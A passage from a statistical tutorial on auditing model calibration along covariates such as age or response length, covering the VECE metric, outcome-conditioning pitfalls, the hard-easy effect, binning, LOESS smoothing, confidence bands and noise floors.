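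Liu and colleagues similarly divide a model's excess squared error, which is how much its error exceeds that of the true probabilities given both the inputs and the covariate. They divide it into three parts, due to limited training data, a model family too simple to fit the truth, and the missing covariate. They prove that the average calibration gap is at most four times the square root of the excess. For squared error, the factor can be reduced from four to one, because an average absolute difference never exceeds the root mean square difference. In the blood-test example, the true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 each differ from 0.7 by 0.2, so the excess is 0.04 and its square root is 0.2, which equals the VECE. By the same bound, a VECE of 10% means that a model with the covariate could in principle lower the mean squared error by at least 0.01.

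In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) trained models of diabetes risk on a US health survey, with and without race and ethnicity as an input. Race is a category, but the same argument applies to a continuous variable. When the race-blind model predicted a risk of 1.15% for Asian patients, close to 2% of them had diabetes. When it predicted 1.9% for White patients, about 1.3% did. Screening is worthwhile above a risk of about 1.5%, so the model would wrongly skip these Asian patients and wrongly screen these White patients. The model that included race and ethnicity did not make these systematic errors. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer* also reports that removing race and ethnicity worsened the calibration of models used to select people for lung screening.

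Adding the covariate does not always help. *Predicting Depression Risk in Patients With Cancer Using Multimodal Data* describes a model that underestimated risk for Black patients and overestimated it for Asian patients, yet adding race and ethnicity did not improve its calibration. The gaps may have been noise, or the groups may have been too small for the model to learn from. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues acknowledge that there can also be good reasons to withhold an attribute such as race. In that case, the audit shows how much withholding it worsens calibration.

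### Conditioning on outcomes

Response length is available to a language model only if it states its confidence after answering. In that case, a gap along length means the same as a gap along an input. If the model states its confidence first, length acts like metadata the model can't see. Length is a questionable proxy for difficulty in both cases. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) finds that models do not consistently write longer responses when questions exceed their ability.

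Covariates that depend on whether the answer was right cause more serious problems. In the extreme case, an auditor sorts the answers into right and wrong. Every right answer given with less than full confidence has a positive residual and every wrong one has a negative residual, so any model that gives such answers looks underconfident when it is right and overconfident when it is wrong.

Difficulty scores can introduce the same error, and it is harder to notice. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly and always reports a confidence of 0.8. It attempts each question five times, and the auditor ranks the questions by how many attempts were correct.

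| Right answers out of 5 | Share of questions | Confidence | Accuracy on these attempts | Accuracy on new attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 ("hard") | 26% | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 41% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 5 ("easy") | 33% | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

The model is perfectly calibrated and all the questions are equally hard. Yet it looks overconfident by 25 points on the questions ranked hardest and underconfident by 20 points on those ranked easiest, and the VECE is about 13%. These gaps appear because the ranking reflects only chance differences in the outcomes, which no model could have predicted.

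Meteorologists and economists face a version of this problem when the public judges forecasts only after a disaster. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes, each the sum of a predictable part and random noise. Two forecasters knew the predictable part. The honest one reported it, while the "extremist" always added 2.5 to it, equal to 2.5 standard deviations of the outcomes. Over all cases, the honest forecaster had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the extremist 6.96. Among the highest 5% of outcomes, the honest forecaster's error was 2.12 and the extremist's 1.61. These outcomes were high partly because the noise was large, so even the best possible forecast looked too low.

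Lerch and colleagues advise against grouping cases by outcome and show that grouping them by forecast is safe. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) notes that separating forecasts by outcome is enough to bias the evaluation. In medicine, this mistake is easy to make with a covariate such as tumour size, which exists only for patients found to have a tumour. All of these patients have the disease, so any model that gave them a risk below 100% appears to have underestimated it.

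### The hard-easy effect

Psychologists have argued for decades about whether people really show a pattern like the one in the table. In a typical study, volunteers answer two-choice questions, such as whether Finland or Zambia has more inhabitants, and state their confidence from 50% to 100%. They tend to be overconfident on hard sets of questions and underconfident on easy ones. Several influential theories attributed this *hard-easy effect* to a bias in how people weigh evidence.

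Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, argued that much of the effect comes from the method. Researchers used the same measured accuracy, which contains chance error, both to rate difficulty and to compute overconfidence. The confidence scale also runs only from 50% to 100%, so random errors can only lower the reports of people who are certain and raise the reports of people who are guessing. These errors produce underconfidence on easy questions and overconfidence on hard ones.

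The choice of questions also affected overconfidence. In 95 samples of questions that researchers had picked informally, people were overconfident by 9 points on average. In 35 samples drawn at random from a defined population, such as all large German cities, they were overconfident by 1 point. Average confidence was 73% in both. Juslin and colleagues think informal selection favours trick questions. An auditor who builds a test set from notoriously difficult cases should expect the same distortion.

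To avoid using the same answers to measure both difficulty and overconfidence, they adopted a method from Klayman and colleagues, splitting the questions into two sets and measuring difficulty on one and overconfidence on the other. In 17 of their own random samples, overconfidence had risen by 6.3 points for each ten-point fall in accuracy. With separate question sets, the rise was 4.2 points. When they also corrected for errors at the ends of the scale, it was 2.0 points and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. They warn that errors in the two corrections may add up.

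The wider dispute was about whether overconfidence is real. Keren wrote in 1997, as quoted by Juslin and colleagues, that there was enough evidence to dismiss the claim that overconfidence is entirely a statistical artefact. Merkle (2009), in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, later derived the conditions for a hard-easy effect mathematically and concluded that all types of judges will nearly always show it. If so, we can learn little about how a judge thinks from observing the effect.

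Only part of this debate applies to an auditor. Psychologists correct for the effects of the scale's ends because they want to know what people believe, apart from any errors in how they use the scale. But a model's users act on the confidence it reports, so if random errors make that confidence too high on hard cases, the gap affects them. The auditor should therefore measure difficulty separately but leave the reported confidences as they are.

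In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem by measuring difficulty independently of the models' results. They told 11 language models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached, and asked each model to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. They then calculated the true probability from US life tables, so luck did not affect the scoring. For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%.

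This is a real hard-easy effect. The question included the width of the range, so the models had the information they needed to avoid the effect. The effect varied greatly between models. Each ten-point rise in difficulty added an average of 1.7 points of overconfidence in the five models marketed as reasoning models, compared with 7.3 points in the other six.

Where no such table exists, the auditor can rate difficulty on one set of attempts and measure the gap on another. For a given question, luck in the first set doesn't affect the second, so a model that reports true probabilities shows no gap. If the model always gives the same answer to the same question, repeated attempts add no information, so the auditor has to rate kinds of question instead, using different questions of the same kind for the two measurements. The auditor can also rate difficulty using other models' results, but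 a wrong answer key makes a question look hard for every model.

### Screening many covariates

When an auditor suspects no particular variable, Kelly and Smyth suggest ranking the available variables by VECE. For their recalibrated census network, years of education had the highest VECE (9.95%), followed by age (9.59%), weekly work hours (7.94%) and census weight (5.06%). They recommend plotting education and age first.

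The ranking suggests where to look for miscalibration but doesn't identify its causes. Census weight estimates how many people a record represents, and it is hard to see why that would affect income, so it may stand in for something else. Related variables can also share one underlying gap. Kelly and Smyth provide a partial check on this. Correcting the network's probabilities along age lowered the VECE for education only to 8.53%, so most of the education gap is separate from the age gap.

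The order of entries with similar VECEs means little, because with a test set of 13,781 people, each VECE has a standard error of roughly 0.35 points. That is about the same as the difference between the VECEs for education and age.

The highest VECE estimate in a long list of covariates also tends to be too high. Suppose 20 covariates all have a true VECE of 2%, and each estimate has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of the 20 estimates will be about 2.9% on average. The auditor selects it partly because its random error was positive, much as the ranking by attempts picked out unlucky questions. This exaggeration grows with the length of the list, and noise also biases each VECE estimate upwards even without selection.

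An auditor can confirm the finding by screening on half of the held-out cases and estimating the gap again on the other half. The second estimate should show the same signs at the same values of the covariate, since a positive VECE alone proves little. The auditor should also report how many variables were screened. If there is a strong reason to examine a variable, such as a known risk to older patients, it is better to name the variable before looking at any results.

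### Ties, skewed variables, missing values and unrecorded outcomes

Kelly and Smyth's full list has two more variables, capital gains and capital losses, and both have a VECE of 1.50%, probably because of ties. Nearly everyone has a value of zero for each variable, so a program that tries to form ten equal groups may end up with only one. With a single group, VECE equals the absolute overall gap, whatever the variable. An auditor can avoid this by treating the zeros as one group and dividing the positive values separately.

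A skewed variable such as text length has a few very large values, so ranges of equal width would put nearly all the texts in the first range. Ranges with equal numbers of texts are safer. Taking logarithms spreads out a plot but doesn't change the true VECE, because texts of the same length still have the same log length.

Cases with a missing covariate belong in a separate group. If the auditor fills in the average age for everyone whose age is unknown, the gap at that age will combine people who are that age with people whose age is unknown. Dropping these cases hides any gap among them, which could be large if, say, ages are missing mostly for emergency admissions.

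Missing outcomes are more dangerous, because the reason for recording an outcome may be related to the outcome itself. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 10% risk of cancer. Doctors order biopsies for 80 of the 100 who have it and 320 of the 900 who do not, based on symptoms the model did not have. Among the 400 patients with biopsies, 20% have cancer, so the model seems to underestimate the risk by ten percentage points. If doctors order biopsies more selectively for older patients than for younger ones, this false gap will vary with age.

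Tests of language models have a similar weakness. Michael and colleagues dropped responses they could not parse, along with 54 hedged answers such as "maybe", then kept only the questions that every model had answered. This left 995 of 1,000 science questions but only 86 of 230 logic questions from a law-school entrance test, on which the models did much worse. If the questions the models failed to finish were mostly ones they would have got wrong, their accuracy on the remaining 86 is too high, and their true overconfidence is larger than measured.

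An auditor can check for this by plotting the share of cases with a recorded outcome along the covariate. The share also limits how far off the measured accuracy can be. If 5% of the outcomes at some age are missing, the accuracy among the recorded cases differs from the accuracy among all cases of that age by at most five percentage points.

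## Estimating the two curves from data

The signed gap at age 63 is an average over everyone aged 63, but a dataset may hold only a handful of such people. The auditor therefore has to borrow cases from nearby ages and decide how far to reach. A wide reach gives a steady estimate that can blur the pattern, and a narrow one gives a noisy estimate. The procedure is otherwise short:

1. Take held-out cases, leaving out any that went into fitting a calibrator.
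2. Compute each case's residual.
3. Sort the cases by the covariate.
4. Average the residuals of neighbouring cases, either in bins or with a smoother. To plot the two curves, average correctness and confidence in the same way.
5. Compute an interval for the gap from the spread of the residuals.
6. Repeat with different bins or a different amount of smoothing, and see whether the pattern survives.

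Plotting the residuals without averaging them helps little. Lindsey and Sheather (2010), in *Model fit assessment via marginal model plots*, warn that the usual residuals from a logistic regression form an uninterpretable pattern even when the model is correct. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the points fall into two strands, one above zero and one below.

### Binning by the covariate

Suppose an auditor observes the accuracies in the running example, where 10,000 people fall into five equal age bands and every confidence is 0.80. The standard error of a band's gap is the standard deviation of its residuals divided by the square root of the number of cases. For people in their fifties, it is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 2,000), or about 0.009. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.018, to each side.

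| Age | Estimated gap | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30–39 | +0.060 | 0.008 | +0.045 to +0.075 |
| 40–49 | +0.030 | 0.008 | +0.014 to +0.046 |
| 50–59 | 0.000 | 0.009 | −0.018 to +0.018 |
| 60–69 | −0.030 | 0.009 | −0.048 to −0.012 |
| 70–79 | −0.060 | 0.010 | −0.079 to −0.041 |

Five bands suit this example, but other numbers would not. The next table shows what the auditor would get from different numbers of equal bands if the true gap fell steadily by 0.3 points per year of age and the data recorded exact ages.

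| Bins | Cases per bin | Largest true gap in any bin | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 0 | ±0.008 |
| 5 | 2,000 | 0.060 | ±0.018 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 0.068 | ±0.025 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.074 | ±0.055 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.074 | ±0.078 |

Using 50 bins instead of five brings the largest estimated gap slightly closer to the true peak of 0.075 but triples the width of the interval. With 50 bins, the difference between two neighbouring estimates has a standard error of 4 points, while the true difference is 0.3 points, so the plot zigzags.

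The last row is a common software default. In *Binned Residual Plot*, Pittau and Su document an R function that uses about √*n* bins when there are at least 100 cases. They acknowledge that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because larger bins reduce noise but more bins reveal more local patterns. The default is reasonable for seeing how a whole cloud of points drifts, but poor for estimating the gap at one age. Kelly and Smyth used ten bins for all their VECE figures, which gave roughly 1,400 people per bin in the census test set and a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points in each.

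An auditor can also start from the required precision and work out how many cases each bin needs. At 80% accuracy, an interval of ±5 points requires about 250 cases per bin, ±2 points about 1,500, and ±1 point about 6,100.

Bins can have equal widths or equal numbers of cases. In the running example, both methods give the same bins. Suppose the same model serves a younger population, with 4,000, 3,000, 2,000, 900 and 100 people in the five age bands, and that the gap is constant within each band. Equal-width bins put the 100 people in their seventies in their own bin. Their gap is −6 points, but the interval is about ±9, so the auditor can't distinguish it from zero. With five equal-count bins, the oldest bin contains those 100 people, the 900 in their sixties and 1,000 in their fifties. The interval narrows to ±1.8 points, but the gap shrinks to −1.7 because the model is nearly or exactly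 calibrated for most people in the bin.

Neither scheme can estimate the gap precisely for people in their seventies from 100 cases. Equal-count bins are the better default because they make every point on the plot about equally reliable, and Kelly and Smyth used them. The auditor should still print each bin's age range, or readers will take the last point as a finding about the very old. If a particular age group matters, it should have its own bin, even if the uncertainty interval is wide.

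Small bins also need a different standard error. Suppose a bin has 20 people, each with a confidence of 0.95, and all 20 answers are right. Every residual is +0.05, so their standard deviation is zero and the gap appears to be known exactly. Yet a perfectly calibrated model would get all 20 right 36% of the time. The auditor can instead use the spread that the confidences imply for a calibrated model,

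$$\text{SE}_0 = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_i s_i(1 - s_i)}$$

and draw limits of ±1.96 SE₀ around zero. Here the limits are about ±0.10, and the observed gap of 0.05 is well inside them.

### Local regression and kernel smoothing

A smoother avoids the sharp cuts between bins by giving each age its own overlapping neighbourhood. In *kernel smoothing*, the estimate at age *v* is a weighted average of the residuals *r*, with weights that shrink as a case's age moves away from *v*:

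$$\hat{g}(v) = \frac{\sum_i K\big((v_i - v)/h\big)\, r_i}{\sum_i K\big((v_i - v)/h\big)}$$

*K* is a bump-shaped function with its peak at zero, and the bandwidth *h* sets how many years the bump covers.

Local regression, or LOESS, fits a small curve in each neighbourhood instead of taking an average. Cleveland and Devlin (1988), in *Locally Weighted Regression*, describe the calculation. To estimate the gap at age 55:

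1. Choose the *span* *f*, the fraction of all cases to use, and find that fraction of cases with ages closest to 55.
2. Let *d* be the distance from 55 to the furthest of them, and give each case the weight (1 − (|*v*ᵢ − 55|/*d*)³)³.
3. Fit a straight line or a quadratic to the residuals of these cases by weighted least squares.
4. Take the height of the fitted line or quadratic at 55 as the estimate, and discard the rest of it.

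The auditor repeats this at every age on the plot. If ages are spread evenly from 30 to 80 and the span is 0.4, the neighbourhood of 55 runs from 45 to 65. A person of 60 gets a weight of 0.67 and a person of 64 gets 0.02.

A larger span gives a smoother curve, and the effect of this smoothing depends on how narrow the true pattern is. Suppose the flaw in the running example were instead a ten-point gap confined to the five years around age 55, and the auditor fitted local quadratics.

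| Span | Ages used at 55 | Standard error at 55 | Average estimate of the ten-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 45 to 65 | 0.011 | 7.3 points |
| 0.85 | 34 to 76 | 0.007 | 3.7 points |

Local quadratics follow bends better than local lines do. When Cleveland and Devlin smoothed measurements of a spiral galaxy's velocity at different positions in the sky, local quadratics with a span of 0.4 followed the peaks and troughs. Local lines needed a span of about 0.1 to do the same, which made the fitted surface very noisy.

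Kelly and Smyth drew their plots with local quadratics and empirically chosen spans between 0.8 and 0.9. With spans this wide, each estimate uses nearly the whole dataset, so the curve is close to a single quadratic fitted to all of it and can show one broad bend. The age pattern of their census network, with overconfidence only in middle age, has that shape, and the network's high VECE, which they computed from bins, independently confirms that the gaps were large. But the smoothing would have flattened most of any further problem confined to a few years of age. Their worst-case gaps also depend on the span, because they are the largest distances between the smoothed curves.

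Some evidence favours fairly wide spans. Austin and Steyerberg (2013), in *Graphical assessment of internal and external calibration of logistic regression models*, ran simulations with 500, 1,000 and 10,000 patients and found that R's default span of 0.75 performed well. But they were smoothing outcomes against predicted risk, and observed risk usually rises steadily with predicted risk. There is no reason to expect a calibration gap to vary so regularly with age. An auditor with thousands of cases can draw the curve at several spans, such as 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75. A pattern that appears only at 0.3 may be noise or real miscalibration over a narrow range, and the auditor can check which by placing bins around it in fresh data.

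### One smoother for both curves

An auditor who plots accuracy and average confidence separately should smooth both in the same way. Suppose a calibrated model's accuracy and confidence both drop by ten points in the five years around age 55. If the auditor smooths the outcomes with a span of 0.85 and the confidences with a span of 0.4, the accuracy curve dips by 3.7 points and the confidence curve by 7.3. The model then appears underconfident by nearly four points, and more data would not remove this error.

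With the same smoother, both curves are wrong by the same amount and the error cancels. Cleveland and Devlin show that a LOESS estimate is a linear combination of the values being smoothed, with multipliers *l*ᵢ(*v*) that depend only on the covariate and the settings. Writing *c*ᵢ for correctness,

$$\sum_i l_i(v)\, c_i - \sum_i l_i(v)\, s_i = \sum_i l_i(v)\,(c_i - s_i)$$

The difference between the two smoothed curves is therefore the smoothed residual. Its expected value is a weighted combination of the true gaps at nearby ages, so if the true gap is zero at every age, the smoothed gap is zero on average, whatever the span. When the model is not calibrated, the smoother still distorts the gap, as in the table above. The same identity holds for kernel smoothing and binning.

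Software that chooses spans automatically can break this match without warning. It tends to choose a different span for each curve because confidences vary smoothly and 0/1 outcomes are noisy. Smoothing the residuals directly avoids the problem, since there is only one curve to fit.

### Turning off the outlier-resistant option

Many smoothing programs can reduce the influence of outliers by fitting a curve, lowering the weight of cases far from it, and fitting again. According to R Documentation's *Scatter Plot Smoothing*, the function `lowess`, an older relative of LOESS, reweights and refits three times by default. SAS's *The LOESS Procedure* recommends such reweighting for data with outliers or with symmetric, long-tailed errors. Data on right and wrong answers fit neither description. When a model is right 80% of the time, its wrong answers are far from the curve, so reweighting would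 reduce the influence of the cases the auditor wants to count.

Giving outliers less weight can badly distort the accuracy curve. Suppose a model's accuracy and confidence are both 0.80 at every age. With right answers coded as 1 and wrong ones as 0, right answers are 0.2 from the first fitted curve and wrong ones are 0.8 from it. The standard method sets a limit at six times the median distance, here 1.2, and refits the curve with each case weighted by (1 − (distance/limit)²)². Right answers get a weight of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.31, so the second fit puts accuracy at about 92%. The median distance is then under 0.08, which lowers the limit to about 0.45. All the wrong answers are farther away than that, so they get no weight and the third fit puts accuracy at 100%. The confidences have no outliers, so their curve stays at 80%, and a perfectly calibrated model looks underconfident by 20 points.

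Some software avoids this problem in part. R Documentation's *Add a lowess smoother without confidence bands* describes a plotting function that turns reweighting off when the outcome is binary and otherwise uses three rounds. This turns it off only for the accuracy curve. Confidences and residuals are not binary, so the function would reweight them, and an auditor who used it for both curves would be comparing two different smoothers. Setting the number of rounds to zero by hand is safer.

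Kelly and Smyth say their LOESS fits assume symmetrically distributed errors. In the Python package skmisc and in R Documentation's *Local Polynomial Regression Fitting*, "symmetric" names the outlier-resistant LOESS setting, so they may have turned it on. If so, it probably did not have its full effect, because several rounds of refitting would have pushed the estimated error rate for 45-year-old heart patients close to zero, and their plot shows 21%. Their ECE and VECE figures are computed from bins and don't depend on this setting.

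### An interval for the gap

Kelly and Smyth put 95% confidence bars on the error curve and the predicted-error curve separately. Where the bars are apart, the gap is likely to be real, but it can also be real where they overlap. Suppose that in a band of 2,000 people, half have a confidence of 0.65 and half 0.95, and the model is right 63% and 93% of the time. The two bars overlap, yet the 95% interval for the gap itself, computed from each person's error minus predicted error, is about 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points, which excludes zero.

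| | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.780 | 0.762 to 0.798 |
| Average confidence | 0.800 | 0.793 to 0.807 |
| Gap, from the residuals | −0.020 | −0.037 to −0.003 |

The interval for the gap excludes zero even though the separate intervals overlap, for two reasons. The chance errors in the two averages are unlikely to reach their extremes in opposite directions at once. The averages also come from the same people, so a sample that happens to contain more of the high-confidence half will have both a higher average confidence and a higher accuracy, and part of the error cancels in the difference. Overlapping intervals therefore don't show whether there is a gap at that age, although intervals that don't overlap do establish one.

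Bowman and Young (1996), in *Graphical Comparison of Nonparametric Curves*, proposed a band based on the standard error of the difference between two curves. In a calibration audit, that standard error comes from the residuals. For a smoothed curve, it is

$$\text{SE}(v) = \sqrt{\sum_i l_i(v)^2\, \text{Var}(r_i)}$$

Cleveland and Devlin's formula assumes that every case has the same variance, but the variance of right and wrong answers depends on accuracy. It is 0.25 at an accuracy of 50% and 0.09 at 90%. The auditor can instead use *s*ᵢ(1 − *s*ᵢ) as the variance of each case to draw limits around zero. Another option is the bootstrap, in which the auditor draws a new sample of the same size from the cases with replacement, smooths its residuals, and repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the curves at each age gives the interval.

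All the intervals so far are *pointwise*: each has a 95% chance of covering the gap at one chosen age. Across five separate age bands, the chance that all five intervals cover their gaps is 0.95⁵, or 77%, and across ten it is 60%. A *simultaneous* band is wide enough to cover the whole curve 95% of the time. For five age bands, this requires about 2.57 standard errors instead of 1.96, so the typical interval in the running example grows from ±0.018 to ±0.023, and the four intervals that excluded zero still exclude it.

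Neighbouring points on a smooth curve share most of their cases, so counting them as separate would make the band too wide. *Binscatter Regressions* (2019), which describes software for the binned plots that economists use, finds the multiplier by simulation. The program keeps the data fixed and draws random normal errors many times. For each draw, it records the largest error anywhere on the curve, measured in standard errors. The multiplier is the value that 95% of these maxima stay below. A companion paper, *On Binscatter* (2019), proves that such bands are valid for equal-count bins, even though the data determine where the cuts fall.

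A pointwise interval is enough for checking an age chosen in advance, such as a clinic's 70-year-old patients. Scanning the curve for ages where the model fails requires the simultaneous band. Neither replaces a test of whether the whole curve differs from zero, as Bowman and Young say of their own band.

Smoothing also causes problems that a larger multiplier doesn't fix. Hall and Horowitz explain that, with conventional settings, a smoother's systematic error is about as large as its random error, which has long made it hard to construct bands that cover the true curve as often as they should. To correct for this, *Binscatter Regressions* recommends computing the band from a more flexible fit than the one plotted. Faraway argues in *What's wrong with simultaneous confidence bands* that the largest uncertainty is often how much to smooth, and that the usual band leaves it out.

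These objections weaken claims about the exact size of the gap more than the claim that a model is miscalibrated. If the model is calibrated at every age, the smoothed residual has no systematic error at any span, so a simultaneous band that excludes zero at some age is evidence of a real gap near that age. But the band may miss the true gap at a particular age by several points, as it would for the narrow flaw in the table of spans. An auditor who needs a figure for 55-year-olds should check the smoothed estimate against a bin centred on 55.

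### Sparse edges and impossible values

At the ends of the age range, all of a case's neighbours are on one side. Suppose the gap falls by 0.3 points a year from +7.5 at age 30. An equally weighted average of people within ten years of 30 covers only ages 30 to 40, so it comes to +6, the gap at 35. Local lines and quadratics can follow the slope and avoid most of this error, but their estimates are noisier. In the running example, with local quadratics and a span of 0.4, the standard error is about 0.011 at age 55 and about 0.02 at either end.

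A skewed covariate makes the estimates in its tail less reliable, because the neighbourhood grows until it contains the required fraction of cases. Few reviews are very long, so the estimate for the longest ones relies on much shorter reviews. The auditor can stop the curve at, for example, the 2nd and 98th percentiles of the covariate and report the cases beyond them as two bins with their own intervals. The auditor should not interpret a sharp upturn at the end of a curve until those bins confirm it.

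Smoothed accuracy can also rise above 1 or fall below 0. Lindsey and Sheather fitted a logistic regression to 164 French restaurants in New York to predict which ones the Michelin guide lists. Every predicted probability was below 1, but the smoothed curve of the predictions rose above 1 for expensive restaurants, because `lowess` extends the local trend without constraining the result to stay between 0 and 1.

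One remedy is to smooth on the logit scale, as logistic regression does, which keeps both curves between 0 and 1. The function described in R Documentation's *Marginal Model Plotting* does this by default for logistic models. Its default curve has only three adjustable components, so it cannot follow more than a simple bend, and the documentation suggests allowing more components when the covariate has many distinct values. The distance between two such curves is also no longer exactly the smoothed residual. Smoothing the residuals, which range from −1 to 1 and average close to zero, is a simpler way to estimate the gap. An auditor who also plots the two curves should do any trimming to the range from 0 to 1 after subtracting one from the other.

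### Several cases from one person or document

All the standard errors above assume independent cases, but hospital data often contain several visits by the same patient, and a test of a language model may contain many questions about one document. If a model misjudges a patient once, it will probably do so again, so the fifth visit adds less information than the first. The patient is also nearly the same age at each visit, so the visits fall in the same bin or neighbourhood.

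If each person contributes *m* cases and any two residuals from the same person have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ. Suppose the 2,000 cases in one age band are five visits each by 400 patients, with a correlation of 0.3. The factor is 2.2, so the standard error rises from 0.009 to about 0.013 and the interval widens from ±0.018 to ±0.026. The interval around the 3-point gap for people in their sixties would then only just exclude zero.

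The bootstrap accounts for repeated cases from the same patient or document if the auditor resamples whole patients or documents with all their cases. When dividing data into training and held-out sets, the auditor should likewise put all of a patient's cases in the same set, so that the model is tested only on patients it wasn't trained on. The auditor must also decide whether to average the gap over visits or over patients. Averaging over visits counts a patient with 50 visits 50 times, which is appropriate for measuring how often the model's confidence is misleading. To describe the typical patient, the auditor should average within each patient first.

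### Older plots, and models trained elsewhere

The binned residual plot that Pittau and Su document usually has the predicted value on its horizontal axis and lines two standard errors above and below zero. Replacing the predicted value with age gives the binned plot of the signed gap. Cook and Weisberg's marginal model plot is the version with two curves. Lindsey and Sheather explain that the analyst uses the same smoother for both curves, for the same reason an auditor should.

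Their examples show that such a plot can reveal a poor fit that a summary figure misses. A regression that predicted the number of defective parts from three manufacturing conditions explained 88% of the variance in 30 observations, but its plots showed a bend along temperature. The bend disappeared when the regression predicted the square root of the defect count instead. In the restaurant data, the plots also showed a poor fit, which improved after the analysts added the logarithm of the dinner price and an interaction between service and decor.

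Cook and Weisberg designed their plot for analysts checking a regression on the data they had used to fit it. An auditor usually has a model that someone else trained on other data, and this changes how to read the plot. When an analyst fits an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept, the calculation forces the class-probability residuals in the training data to add up to zero, and to have no straight-line trend along any input:

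$$\sum_i (y_i - p_i) = 0, \qquad \sum_i (y_i - p_i)\, v_i = 0$$

On its training data, such a model's calibration error can curve with age, but it cannot trend steadily from underestimated to overestimated risk across the age range. That trend could still appear in new patients.

Austin and Steyerberg call agreement in the development sample internal calibration and agreement in other samples external calibration. In their simulations, LOESS plots also showed poor external calibration when a model had overfitted its development sample. For a model trained elsewhere, neither the average residual nor its slope has to be zero, so both are informative. The average may reflect a general difference between the two populations, such as a disease that is more common at the new hospital. To separate this from the pattern along age, the auditor can report the overall gap and then plot how much the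 gap at each age differs from it.

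## Telling a real gap from noise

An estimated VECE is above zero even when the model is perfectly calibrated, because the calculation takes the absolute value of each age band's error, so chance errors don't cancel. To judge whether a VECE of 2% or 4% is large, an auditor needs to know what VECE a calibrated model would get with the same number of cases.

### The noise floor

Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues (2022), in *Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions*, say that binned calibration errors hit a "noise floor". For the VECE, the floor follows from the standard errors of the bins. If the true gap in a bin is zero and the bin holds more than a few dozen cases, its average residual is roughly normal, with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the bin's standard error. The average absolute value of a standard normal variable *Z* is

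$$\mathbb{E}\lvert Z \rvert = \sqrt{2/\pi} \approx 0.80$$

so the bin contributes about 0.8 standard errors, and the whole VECE comes to

$$\text{floor} \approx 0.80 \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\text{SE}_b$$

With *B* bins of equal size and the same confidence *s* everywhere, this is 0.80 √(*s*(1 − *s*)*B*/*n*).

In the running example, each band of 2,000 people has a standard error of about 0.009, so the floor is 0.007. The VECE of 0.036 is five times the floor. If the dataset had only 1,000 people, split into ten bins of 100, each bin would have a standard error of 0.04 and the floor would rise to 0.032. A VECE of 0.03 from that dataset would not be evidence of miscalibration.

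The floor grows with the square root of the number of bins. If the auditor in the running example used 100 bins instead of five, the floor would also be 0.032. More data do not help if the auditor uses them only to make more bins. With ten cases per bin at a confidence of 0.8, the floor is about 10%, whether the dataset has a thousand cases or a million. Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues prove in general that, for bins of confidence, the expected error of a calibrated model never falls to zero if the number of cases per bin stays bounded while the bins get narrower. With ten bins at the same confidence of 0.8, an auditor needs about 10,000 cases to bring the floor down to 1%.

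It is tempting to subtract the floor from the estimate, but this overcorrects. Noise inflates an absolute value only when it can change the sign of the gap, which becomes unlikely as the gap grows:

| True gap in the bin, in standard errors | Average absolute estimate, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 2.02 |
| 3 | 3.00 |

In the running example, the model is calibrated for people in their fifties, and only that band adds noticeable bias. The VECE estimate would therefore average 0.037 over repeated samples, compared with a true value of 0.036. Subtracting the floor would lower that average to 0.030, which is further from the true value.

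Binning can also make the estimated calibration error too small. Kelly and Smyth cite a proof of this by Kumar, Liang and Ma, which applies because gaps in opposite directions within a bin offset each other, even with unlimited data. Sampling noise raises the estimate and coarse bins lower it, but the two errors may differ in size.

### The heart-disease network again

Kelly and Smyth tested their heart-disease network on 15,000 patients and reported an ECE of 0.74% and a VECE of 2.04% for age. Ten equal bins hold 1,500 patients each. The paper does not give the individual confidences, but if they were spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the noise floor would be about 0.8% for both measures.

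The ECE of 0.74% is therefore slightly below what a perfectly calibrated network would score on average, so it doesn't show any error along confidence. The network could still have a small error. If the true gap were half a percentage point in every bin, the estimate would average about 0.9%, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points, so 0.74% would be an ordinary result.

The VECE of 2.04% is about six standard deviations above its floor, so the age pattern is real. Noise alone can account for all of the ECE but only a small part of the VECE, so the contrast between them is sharper than the two figures suggest.

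### Three null hypotheses

The floor is only an average, so to test whether an estimate is too large to be noise, the auditor needs the full distribution of values that noise can produce. The simplest way to get it is by simulation. The auditor generates perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets with no gap and computes the VECE of each in the same way as for the real data. The p-value is the share of these datasets whose VECE is at least as large as the observed value. "No gap" can mean three different things, and each requires its own simulation.

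| Null hypothesis | How to simulate it | What a rejection shows |
|---|---|---|
| All confidences are right | Redraw each outcome, with probability *s* of being correct | Some confidences are wrong, perhaps for reasons unrelated to the covariate |
| The average gap is zero at every value of the covariate | Multiply each residual by a random sign or a normal draw | There is a gap somewhere along the covariate |
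| The gap is the same at every value of the covariate | Shuffle the covariate values among the cases | The gap changes along the covariate |

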